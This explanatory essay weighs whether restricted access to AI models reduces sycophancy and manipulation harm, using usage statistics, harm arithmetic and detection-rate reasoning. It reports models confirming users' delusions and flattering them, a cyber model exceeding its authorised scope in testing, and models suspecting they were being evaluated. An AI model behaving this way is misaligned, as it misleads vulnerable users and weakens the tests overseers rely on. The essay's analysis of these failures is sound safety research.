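# Whether restricting access to an AI model reduces manipulation harms or only hides them

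## What does restricting access to a model change?

After training a large language model, a company can keep it for its own staff, share it with a few chosen organisations, sell it to one class of subscriber or open it to everybody. Restricted access means any arrangement that lets only some people use a model, while broad deployment means release to the general public or to most of a product's users. Developers restricted several of their strongest models in 2026, mainly because they feared hacking. These decisions also changed how many people the models could flatter or mislead, and how much anyone could learn about such failures.

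### Sycophancy, manipulation and misuse

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interests. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) describes a pattern in which models "single-mindedly pursue human approval", and collects reports of harm, including financial loss, bad medical outcomes, emotional dependence and delusional thinking.

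Ordinary training can produce a tendency to flatter users. After a model has learned to predict text, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, or collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, and then adjust the model towards the answers they rate highly. Raters mostly reward good answers, but they sometimes reward an answer because it praised their essay or took their side in a quarrel, and the training procedure does not distinguish between the two kinds of approval. Over many adjustments, a slight preference among raters can become a marked tendency in the model. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, as was presumably the case at OpenAI, which withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days in April 2025 because of the flattery.

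Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment to change their beliefs or choices, whether or not the model or its developer intends it. It overlaps with sycophancy, as when a model's praise talks a user out of seeing a doctor. But a model that accepts a wrong date because the user insists on it is sycophantic and hardly manipulative. Manipulation also doesn't require agreement, since a companion chatbot can manipulate a user by making them feel guilty for logging off.

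A model can also change minds legitimately. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026, for Google DeepMind) distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. By these definitions, a model that uses accurate figures to persuade a smoker to quit is not manipulating them. King's definition of manipulation requires a harmful choice, but there is reason to drop that condition, since a model that bypasses one user's judgment to steer them towards something harmless may harm the next user.

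In misuse, by contrast, a third party such as a fraudster uses a model to manipulate other people, and the model does what its user asked. Much of the experimental work concerns this case. King reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India, in which researchers prompted models to manipulate people on topics such as investments and dietary supplements. They measured efficacy (whether the model changed minds) and propensity (how often it tried manipulative tactics), the latter both with and without an explicit instruction to manipulate. The models were most manipulative when instructed to be, but the results without that instruction are the relevant ones for sycophancy. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

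Restricting access affects misuse and sycophancy differently. A company can screen applicants for bad intentions, so a vetted programme may stop a good deal of misuse. Sycophancy requires no bad intention, and the person it harms is usually the user. The usual vetting does not identify people whom flattery would hurt, so it reduces this harm only to the extent that it lowers the number of users or changes who they are.

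### Levels of access in late 2026

Every model begins in internal-only use. A current example is a model at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that outsiders know by the codename Model 4. It became known through *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an outside safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that three recent unreleased models were behind the productivity gains Anthropic's staff described. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, identifies Anthropic's 9 November release as a variant of one of these, Model 3, and treats Model 4 as still internal at that time.

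OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small test group of selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Red as a tier for authorised vulnerability research and security testing. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using the model, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The group may well be larger by now, since The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI planned to admit all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks.

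A partner programme admits more organisations, usually by application. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two verification programmes through which vetted organisations can use the model of that name, one for security teams and one for life scientists. The model was still restricted in late November, when The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that an Indian email and software company had gained access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that Claude Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product.

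Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to governments and trusted partners through a partner programme. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that in October, within weeks of that release, Google opened the model to developers and to subscribers on its two upper plans, the cheaper of which costs $20 a month in the US. Access is still limited to these groups, but almost any adult with a bank card can subscribe.

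Claude Fable 5.2, which is in general release, and Mythos 5.2, which is restricted, are the same underlying model. Fable's filters block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, and another Claude model answers those requests instead. Mythos users meet fewer blocks. The filters don't affect conversations about a marriage or a business plan. If the underlying model tends to flatter people, Fable's users presumably get the flattery too, so restricting access to Mythos 5.2 protects almost nobody from it.

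### Why developers held these models back

The best-known restriction began in April 2026, when Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at cybersecurity. In testing, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had not required the decision. About 50 partners had access at the start, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026), and the terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that all of them had code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic.

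Later restrictions had similar reasons. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Cyber because it feared the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google started with a small group of testers focused on cyber defence and planned to widen access once it judged the model robust enough. Anthropic cites the risks of cyberattacks and biological misuse for restricting Mythos 5.2. Internal-only use needs less explanation, since a company has to test a model before it can responsibly share it. Even there, the concern on record is technical. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, to guard against damage to its own infrastructure.

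Any effect on manipulation is therefore a side effect of restricting access, which also changed how Anthropic treated some of its test results. Anthropic called its evaluations of ordinary conversation, including those on user wellbeing and political bias, "less relevant" for a model with so few users, and put the results in an appendix. It still ran them, and outside groups tested Mythos Preview for harmful manipulation among other risks.

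### Failure rate, harm and knowledge

Disputes about restriction tend to run together a model's failure rate, the number of people it harms, and what anyone knows about either.

The failure rate is the share of conversations in which the model shows the unwanted behaviour, for a stated mix of users and uses. The usage mix is the distribution of users, topics, languages and conversation lengths that the model meets, and a failure rate means little without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flatters harmfully in 2 percent of conversations about relationships and in 0.01 percent of conversations about code. If one public conversation in ten concerns relationships and the rest concern code, the failure rate is

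0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01% ≈ 0.21%.

In a partner programme that handles only code, the measured manipulation rate has fallen about twentyfold, to 0.01 percent, even though the model is the same.

Published failure rates also apply only to the kind of use that was tested. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to stay within authorised scope. IBTimes Australia reports that, without deployment safety instructions, it went out of bounds in 0.07 percent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. That is a large improvement at security work, but it doesn't show how the model would answer a lonely teenager, who will probably never have access to it.

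Exposure is the number of people a model could harm, or the number of conversations in which it could harm them. The number of conversations multiplied by the failure rate gives the expected number of harmful conversations. At a failure rate of 0.21 percent, ten million conversations a day would include about 21,000 harmful ones, and a thousand conversations of the same kind would include about two. Restricting access lowers this number by reducing exposure, even if the developer does not understand why the model fails.

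The number covers only harm from the restricted model. People without access to a new model mostly keep using an older one, which has its own failure rate. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by essentially all available measures. If it was also less sycophantic than earlier models, the public used a more flattering model than the partners did while access was restricted.

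Restricting access to a model usually reduces both people's exposure to its failures and what can be learned about them. Rare failures appear less often when there are fewer conversations, and some kinds have no chance to appear when the model is used for fewer purposes. If complaints fall after a restriction, the harm may have fallen, or the people who would have noticed it may have lost access. Outsiders are the least able to tell which. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was studying the pace of research, so this is only an analogy, but an outside study of how an internal model treats staff would depend on similar permission.

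Releasing a model widely does not by itself inform the public. When Georgetown Law wrote about chatbots already on the market, it still had to ask companies how many complaints of sycophancy they had received and how they tracked them. A restricted programme can allow closer study of each conversation. Anthropic by default retains data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some customers who already have a no-retention arrangement may keep it for now. Such monitoring would catch flattery only if someone had set it up to look for it.

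### The case for restriction and the case for broad deployment

The argument for restriction is that harm from a manipulative model grows with the number of people who talk to it, and that fixing the model later does not restore the savings someone lost by following its advice. A developer can look for failures without wide release, using tests, replays of past conversations and small groups of informed volunteers. Restriction meanwhile keeps the model away from people who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

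Restricting access reduces manipulation harms only if the excluded public is better off with its present models than with the new one. The substitutes for public use must also find most of the flaws the public would have found. That is already in some doubt, since Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The developer must also repair the flaws it finds before it widens access, and it may not have long. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months passed between the decision to withhold Mythos Preview and the release of the first public model of its class. If a flaw goes unnoticed during such an interval, the restriction only delays its reaching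 the public.

Advocates of broad deployment can reply that some failures occur only when ordinary users bring combinations of moods, languages, topics and persistence that no tester would think to try. A model that is never used in those conditions looks safer than it is. Its developer then trains a successor by the same methods, and the flaw appears in a more capable system on which more people rely. On this view, the early harm is necessary for a correction that protects everyone who comes afterwards.

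That argument depends on wide use bringing manipulation to light, which is far from obvious because flattered users are often content and may not complain. Someone at the company must then recognise the signal and act on it, and the correction must prevent more harm than occurs in the meantime. Even if all this is true, it justifies only as much exposure as detection requires. An advocate of release to hundreds of millions of people would still have to show that a trial with a few hundred thousand representative users would have missed the failure.

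## How much harm does a smaller user base avoid?

The case for restriction rests on a multiplication. Over any period, the harm a model does through flattery or manipulation is roughly

harm = N × f × p × s,

where N is the number of conversations, f the failure rate, p the probability that a failure harms someone, and s the average severity of that harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a million conversations a day with a model, that it endorses a bad investment in one of every thousand, and that one in ten of those users follows the advice and loses $200. The users then lose $20,000 a day. If the developer admits only one user in a hundred and nothing else changes, they lose $200.

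Retraining a model lowers f, and a warning that persuades users to check the model's advice lowers p. Restricting access lowers N, but it also changes the mix of users, so it can raise or lower f and p.

### One week of Claude conversations

The most detailed public figures for f and p come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Both lead authors were at Anthropic, and the paper later appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

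The researchers measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A conversation has reality distortion potential if the model confirms a false belief or lets it pass. It has value judgment distortion potential if the user leaves moral judgments to the model, and action distortion potential if the user leaves it decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a former partner. Each type has four levels, from none to severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is a mild reality distortion, and confirming a user's belief in a government plot is a severe one.

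Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent and those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7 percent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one for the three kinds of potential and for four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the model, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. Where Opus found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. The researchers' software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

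To check the ratings, a person scored 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74 percent of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96 percent. That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. For reality distortion, Opus rated about five times as many conversations moderate as severe. If it had rated even one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe count. Errors in the other direction would make the count too low. The screening step also loses some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12 percent of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

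The table combines the paper's rates with the more detailed ones in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 245 | about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
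| Action | about 1 in 47 | about 1 in 113 | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Severe vulnerability occurred in about 1 conversation in 300, more often than any of the severe distortions. It refers to the user's situation, such as an acute crisis, and does not measure whether the model answered well.

The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm varied widely by topic. It was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle (a chart in Anthropic's summary puts it nearer 9.5 percent), roughly 5 percent for healthcare and for society and culture, and under 1 percent for software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use. Limiting access to a small group of programmers therefore avoids more of this harm than the group's size alone would suggest, and opening a coding tool to many more programmers would add relatively little.

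In the severe cases, Claude told users that imagined surveillance was "CONFIRMED", or agreed that they were prophets. In others it wrote dozens of romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Reality distortion most often came through sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for these answers, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and accepted them with little resistance. The study therefore measures sycophancy and dependence better than it measures a model steering people towards some end. Its rates also include more than model failures, since a user who delegates every decision raises the action rating even when the model's advice is sound.

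### From potential harm to actual harm

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did afterward. They counted distortion as actual only when the conversation contained some sign of it, such as a user reporting that they had acted on a false belief, or returning after sending a message the model had drafted to say "it wasn't me". They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations (95 percent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.052) and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent (0.016 to 0.021).

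These figures allow a rough estimate of p. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and about 720 contained signs that a user had adopted the distorted belief, a ratio of one in ten. For actions, the ratio was about 270 to 13,172, or one in fifty. The ratios rose with the amplifying factors, most steeply with attachment and with treating the model as an authority. Removing a random half of users therefore lowers only N, while protecting the most attached users also lowers p.

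Sharma and colleagues call their rates of actual distortion a likely lower bound. Users who regret following the model's advice may never return to say so, and those who still believe in an imagined plot would have no regret to report. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they would miss a user who asked for advice in one chat and described the consequences in another.

This reasoning is right about missed cases, but it doesn't show how much harm Claude caused. A person who already believed that neighbours were spying on them might have confronted the neighbours without any chatbot. The researchers also checked the classifiers for actual distortion on only a handful of positive examples. More people probably acted on a distorted belief than were counted, but the number who did so because of Claude could be higher or lower than the count.

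### Approval ratings and the trend during 2025

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average, and this held for all three types of distortion. Even users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values.

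If a developer trains on such ratings, a larger user base could raise the next model's failure rate as well as the number of failures by the current one. The researchers looked for this effect in a preference model, the component that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the preference model didn't strongly favour disempowering answers, but it didn't reliably filter them out either.

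In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain it. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to them. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations. Anthropic says that sycophancy declined with each model generation, which makes a change in users more plausible. Whatever the cause, a rate from December 2025 is only a rough guide to a model released a year later.

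### People in distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages overstates the share of users affected.

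The Australian Psychological Society applied the first two shares to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gives no new prevalence estimates. If the shares had stayed the same, the two groups would have grown to about 630,000 and 1.35 million.

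These counts of people in distress give an estimate of how many especially vulnerable people a widely used model reaches, but they don't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. To estimate harm, we would also need to know how often the model answered these people badly and how often a bad answer made things worse.

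OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially. When a condition is this rare, a detector that wrongly flags even a tiny share of healthy users can flag more healthy users than ill ones. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users in a given week but only 0.01 percent of messages, because even someone in crisis mostly sends messages without such signs. A programme with 10,000 people drawn at random from ChatGPT's users would include about seven with possible signs in a given week. A real partner programme would not be a random sample, so its number could be well below or above seven.

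### The arithmetic at three scales

The daily totals below are the Claude rates multiplied by the number of conversations, assuming the mix of uses is the same for every size of user base.

| Conversations a day | Severe reality distortion potential | Severe user vulnerability | Signs of actual reality distortion | Signs of actual action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 76 | 300 | 48 | 18 |
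| 10 million | 7,600 | 30,000 | 4,800 | 1,800 |
| 1 billion | 760,000 | 3 million | 480,000 | 180,000 |

By this count, a developer that limits a model to 100 thousand conversations a day instead of 10 million prevents about 4,750 conversations with signs of actual reality distortion each day. If the alternative is a billion conversations a day, the limit prevents almost 480,000. These numbers are large even though 99.95 percent of conversations show no such signs, and they are the strongest evidence for restriction.

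The totals count conversations, and one person can account for many of them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people in delusional spirals and found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages. A person in such a spiral encounters this failure repeatedly, while most users never do. Admitting fewer people lowers the expected number of spirals but does not help an admitted user who falls into one. Limiting very long conversations might help that user more, even if it hardly changed the total number of conversations.

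The evidence is weakest for severity, because nobody has a common unit for comparing harms such as a lost friendship and a lost week's wages. The choice of unit still matters, because mild reality distortion potential was about 22 times as common as severe potential. If a severe case is less than 22 times as bad as a mild one, most of the harm lies in the mild cases, which would attract little attention individually. If it is hundreds of times as bad, nearly all the harm falls on a small number of people.

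### What excluded users do instead

All of this treats a conversation that doesn't take place with the restricted model as one that doesn't take place at all. But most excluded users keep using another model, so the harm avoided is the difference between the two. Write h for the expected harm per conversation, which is f × p × s. If the developer keeps N conversations away from its new model and a share q of them move to another model, then

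harm avoided = N × (h of the new model − q × h of the other model).

The 10 million conversations in the table include 4,800 signs of actual reality distortion a day. If restriction excludes these users and nine in ten of their conversations move to a model that does the same harm per conversation, it prevents only 480 of the 4,800. If the other model does twice as much harm per conversation, the excluded users' conversations include 8,640 signs a day, 3,840 more than without the restriction.

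Nobody seems to have measured q. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) says transcripts can't show whom users would have asked instead, and calls that question central to judging how much weight AI guidance carries. For a new model that the public has never used, q is presumably close to 1.

The value of h differs between models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of the same ChatGPT model, released seven weeks apart, on tests built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. The older version gave disallowed answers in 49 percent of the cases about emotional reliance, and the newer one in 2 percent. In cases involving delusions, psychosis or mania, the rate fell from 73 to 7 percent. The gap would be smaller in ordinary use, but users of the older version were still worse off.

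Differences between companies can be as large. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined six models' emotionally validating replies in delusional conversations. Among the open-source models, 73 to 81 percent of these replies were unsafe, compared with less than 5 percent for each of the two proprietary models. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked models about a dementia care practice that risked deceiving patients, varied the social pressure in the question, and scored the answers against seven quality criteria. Under the least pressure, Mistral Large met 6.0 criteria on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 5.2. Under the most pressure, GPT-5 met 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 1.6 and Mistral Large met 0.2. A user who chose a substitute based on its answers under low pressure could easily have picked Mistral Large, the model that gave in most when the pressure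 was high.

People shut out of an expensive new model may well turn to a smaller or older one. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on questions about medical records under increasing pressure. Smaller models generally gave in more often as the pressure rose. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two of the strongest models in the comparison, gave in occasionally. On this evidence, the typical substitute is more sycophantic than the model it replaces, at least when a user pushes back.

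Claude Mythos Preview appears to have been a case of this kind. For a study of personal guidance, Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and removed repeat users. In about 6 percent of the remaining conversations, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these, in 25 percent of those about relationships and in 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic then gave newer models the opening part of real conversations in which earlier Claude models had flattered the user, presented the earlier replies as the newer models' own, and graded what they wrote next. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were less sycophantic than their predecessors, and Opus 4.7 had half the rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions.

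While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, people who stayed with an older Claude model probably got more flattery than Mythos Preview would have given them, though those who moved to Opus 4.7 lost little. By a rough calculation, 10 million conversations a day would include some 72,000 about relationships (about 12 percent of the guidance conversations) and 18,000 sycophantic answers to them. A model with half the failure rate would give 9,000, so withholding it would result in 9,000 more sycophantic answers a day, assuming that the improvement in Anthropic's stress test carries over to ordinary use.

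The substitution objection doesn't always favour release. New models can be more sycophantic than old ones, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed, and when they are, keeping people on the old model avoids harm. A model can also flatter less often but do more damage each time, because its arguments are more persuasive or because users trust it more. The tests above measure f but provide little information about p or s. A developer that wants to justify a restriction by the harm it avoids should therefore compare the new model with the one excluded users would otherwise use, on the same conversations.

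### Withheld benefits and postponed exposure

Restriction also keeps good answers from people. Some users told Claude that they had come to it because they couldn't find or afford a professional, and Anthropic saw this in high-stakes questions about immigration, infant care, medication doses and debt. At the 0.048 percent rate of actual belief distortion, restriction blocks about 2,079 other conversations for each one that would distort a belief. Counting only that harm, and assuming people have no substitute, restriction has a net benefit only if the value of an average conversation is less than about one two-thousandth of the harm in one that distorts belief.

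It is hard to say whether an average conversation clears that bar. A programmer who saves an hour has clearly benefited. The evidence is less encouraging for personal advice. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found discernible long-term benefits to wellbeing. Substitution also reduces the benefits lost through restriction, because people who keep using an older model still get most of what the new one offers. The people who lose most are those with questions that only the new model could have answered well.

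Delaying the release of a flawed model reduces the public's time with the flaw only if the model's replacement is not delayed by as much. Suppose a company would otherwise release the model today and replace it in a year. If it waits 90 days and then releases the model unchanged, the public spends 275 days with the flaw instead of 365, and restriction has avoided about a quarter of the harm. If the replacement is also 90 days late, restriction has avoided none of it. The harm may even grow, because more people are using AI by then. ChatGPT went from more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026.

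Repairing a flaw reduces total harm far more than delaying release does. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. If a repair cuts harm by the lower figure, a company that finds and repairs the flaw during 90 days of restricted use exposes the public to the equivalent of 96 days of the original harm over a year. A company that releases the model immediately, discovers the flaw through public use and repairs it on day 60 exposes the public to the equivalent of 167 days. A company that restricts the model for 90 days, misses the flaw and then releases the model exposes the public to the full 275 days.

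## How rare a failure can a restricted deployment detect?

A developer's chance of finding a flaw during a 90-day restriction depends partly on the number of conversations in that time. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not occur in a programme with ten thousand.

Detection capacity is the rarest failure, or the smallest change in failure rate, that a deployment and its monitoring would reveal within a stated time. In the formulas below, p is the failure rate (f in the harm calculation above), and s is now sensitivity, the probability that someone reports a harmful conversation or a monitor flags it.

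### The chance that a failure occurs

A single conversation passes without the failure with probability 1 − p. If conversations are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model fails in 1 conversation in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 conversations is only about 63 percent, because some batches of that size contain two or three failures and others contain none. After 3,000 conversations, the chance is 95 percent. For any failure rate p, the number of conversations n needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one failure satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p.

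Medical researchers use the same relation in reverse and call it the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in any of n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its risk is 3/n. By this rule, 30,000 conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 10,000, though the true rate could be far lower, or zero. If the developer then opened the model to 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 1,000 failures a day.

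The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages and sexes. If only 300 of the 30,000 conversations were about relationships, the clean record rules out only failure rates above 1 in 100 for that topic.

Some requests are much more likely to fail than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each request its own probability of failure, p_i. The chance of at least one failure is then one minus the product of the chances of passing, or 1 − ∏(1 − p_i). If the restricted conversations are a random draw from what the public would ask, the simpler formula with the average p still gives the right answer. If they are not, adding more conversations does not make up for risky requests that nobody in the programme makes. Jones and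 colleagues are mainly concerned with scale, since a model can behave well throughout a small beta test and still fail somewhere among billions of requests. They therefore forecast rare failures from small samples.

### Failures that nobody reports

A failure can happen without the developer learning of it. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The formula accounts for thoroughness through sensitivity, s, the probability that a harmful conversation leads to a report. If a conversation is harmful with probability p, it leads to a report with probability p × s, so a 95 percent chance of at least one report takes about 3/(ps) conversations. The table assumes that one harmful conversation in a hundred leads to a report.

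| Failure rate (p) | Conversations for a 95% chance of one failure | Conversations for a 95% chance of one report (s = 1%) | Time to reach that at 100 thousand a day | Time to reach that at 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million | 30 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 million | 300 days | 7 hours |
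| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 million | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 billion | 82 years | 30 days |

A programme that handles 100,000 conversations a day and relies on user complaints can therefore expect to learn within 90 days of failures that occur in as few as about 1 in 30,000 conversations. It would probably miss failures much rarer than that.

Nobody has measured s for manipulation, but one study of user ratings helps in judging the 1 percent. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations and clicked thumbs up or thumbs down in about 2 percent of them. If harmed users rated as often as everyone else, and always negatively, s would be about 2 percent. It may be lower for manipulation, because a flattered user may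 never notice the problem, whereas a developer usually notices when code doesn't run. Sharma and colleagues also found that distorting conversations on Claude received more approval than average. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites work showing that such ratings are also noisy and mostly amount to a crude yes or no, so the model's developer may not be able to work out what went wrong even from a thumbs down.

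Drug safety monitoring also depends largely on voluntary reports. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies, in which a median of 94 percent of adverse drug reactions, and 95 percent of serious ones, went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4 percent were reported to the national monitoring programme. Some estimates of reporting are higher. One study found that the American reporting system received reports of 20 to 33 percent of the minimum number of serious events its researchers expected. Still, if doctors often report about one serious reaction in twenty, a reporting rate of 1 percent is not a pessimistic guess for chatbot users who may not know that anything has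 gone wrong.

Software can detect more user reactions than users choose to report. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each message that followed an answer, and it found a positive or negative signal in about 8 percent of all turns, more than 13 times as many as users had rated. *WildFeedback* (2024) used a similar method on 148,715 multi-turn chats with ChatGPT and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of them, about 9 percent. Because both methods identify failures by the user's displeasure, they would detect a programmer's frustration with a broken build but miss harm to a satisfied user, such as one who thanks the model for confirming a false belief that the neighbours are spies.

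### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that checks conversations for the failure itself doesn't depend on the user's mood, but it can raise many false alarms because there are so many harmless conversations. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90 percent of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves 99 percent of harmless ones alone (its specificity). In a million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 8 percent of its 10,890 alarms would be correct.

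As the failure becomes rarer, the proportion of alarms that are correct falls almost as fast. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, about 1 in 1,100 of the same monitor's alarms is correct. For half its alarms to be correct, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.91 percent at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 99.9991 percent at 1 in 100,000. OpenAI describes the same tradeoff in its monitoring of distressed users, where it accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

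A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If a second reader of the flagged conversations is as accurate as the first, 810 true cases and about 100 false ones remain, so 89 percent of the confirmed alarms are right. But the errors may not be independent. Two models that both see warmth where a clinician would see flattery will miss the same cases, and clinicians often disagree too. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in serious distress agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Any one message may also contain little evidence. OpenAI notes that in conversations about self-harm and harm to others, signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary talk.

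The share of alarms that are correct does not depend on the size of the deployment, but the number staff must read does. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this monitor would raise about 1,100 alarms a day in a programme with 100,000 daily conversations, and staff could read them all. With 100 million daily conversations, it would raise 1.1 million. The developer could still read a random 1,200 of those and find about 100 real cases, which is enough to establish that the failure exists. But the other true alarms would go unread, and the users involved might not get help they needed.

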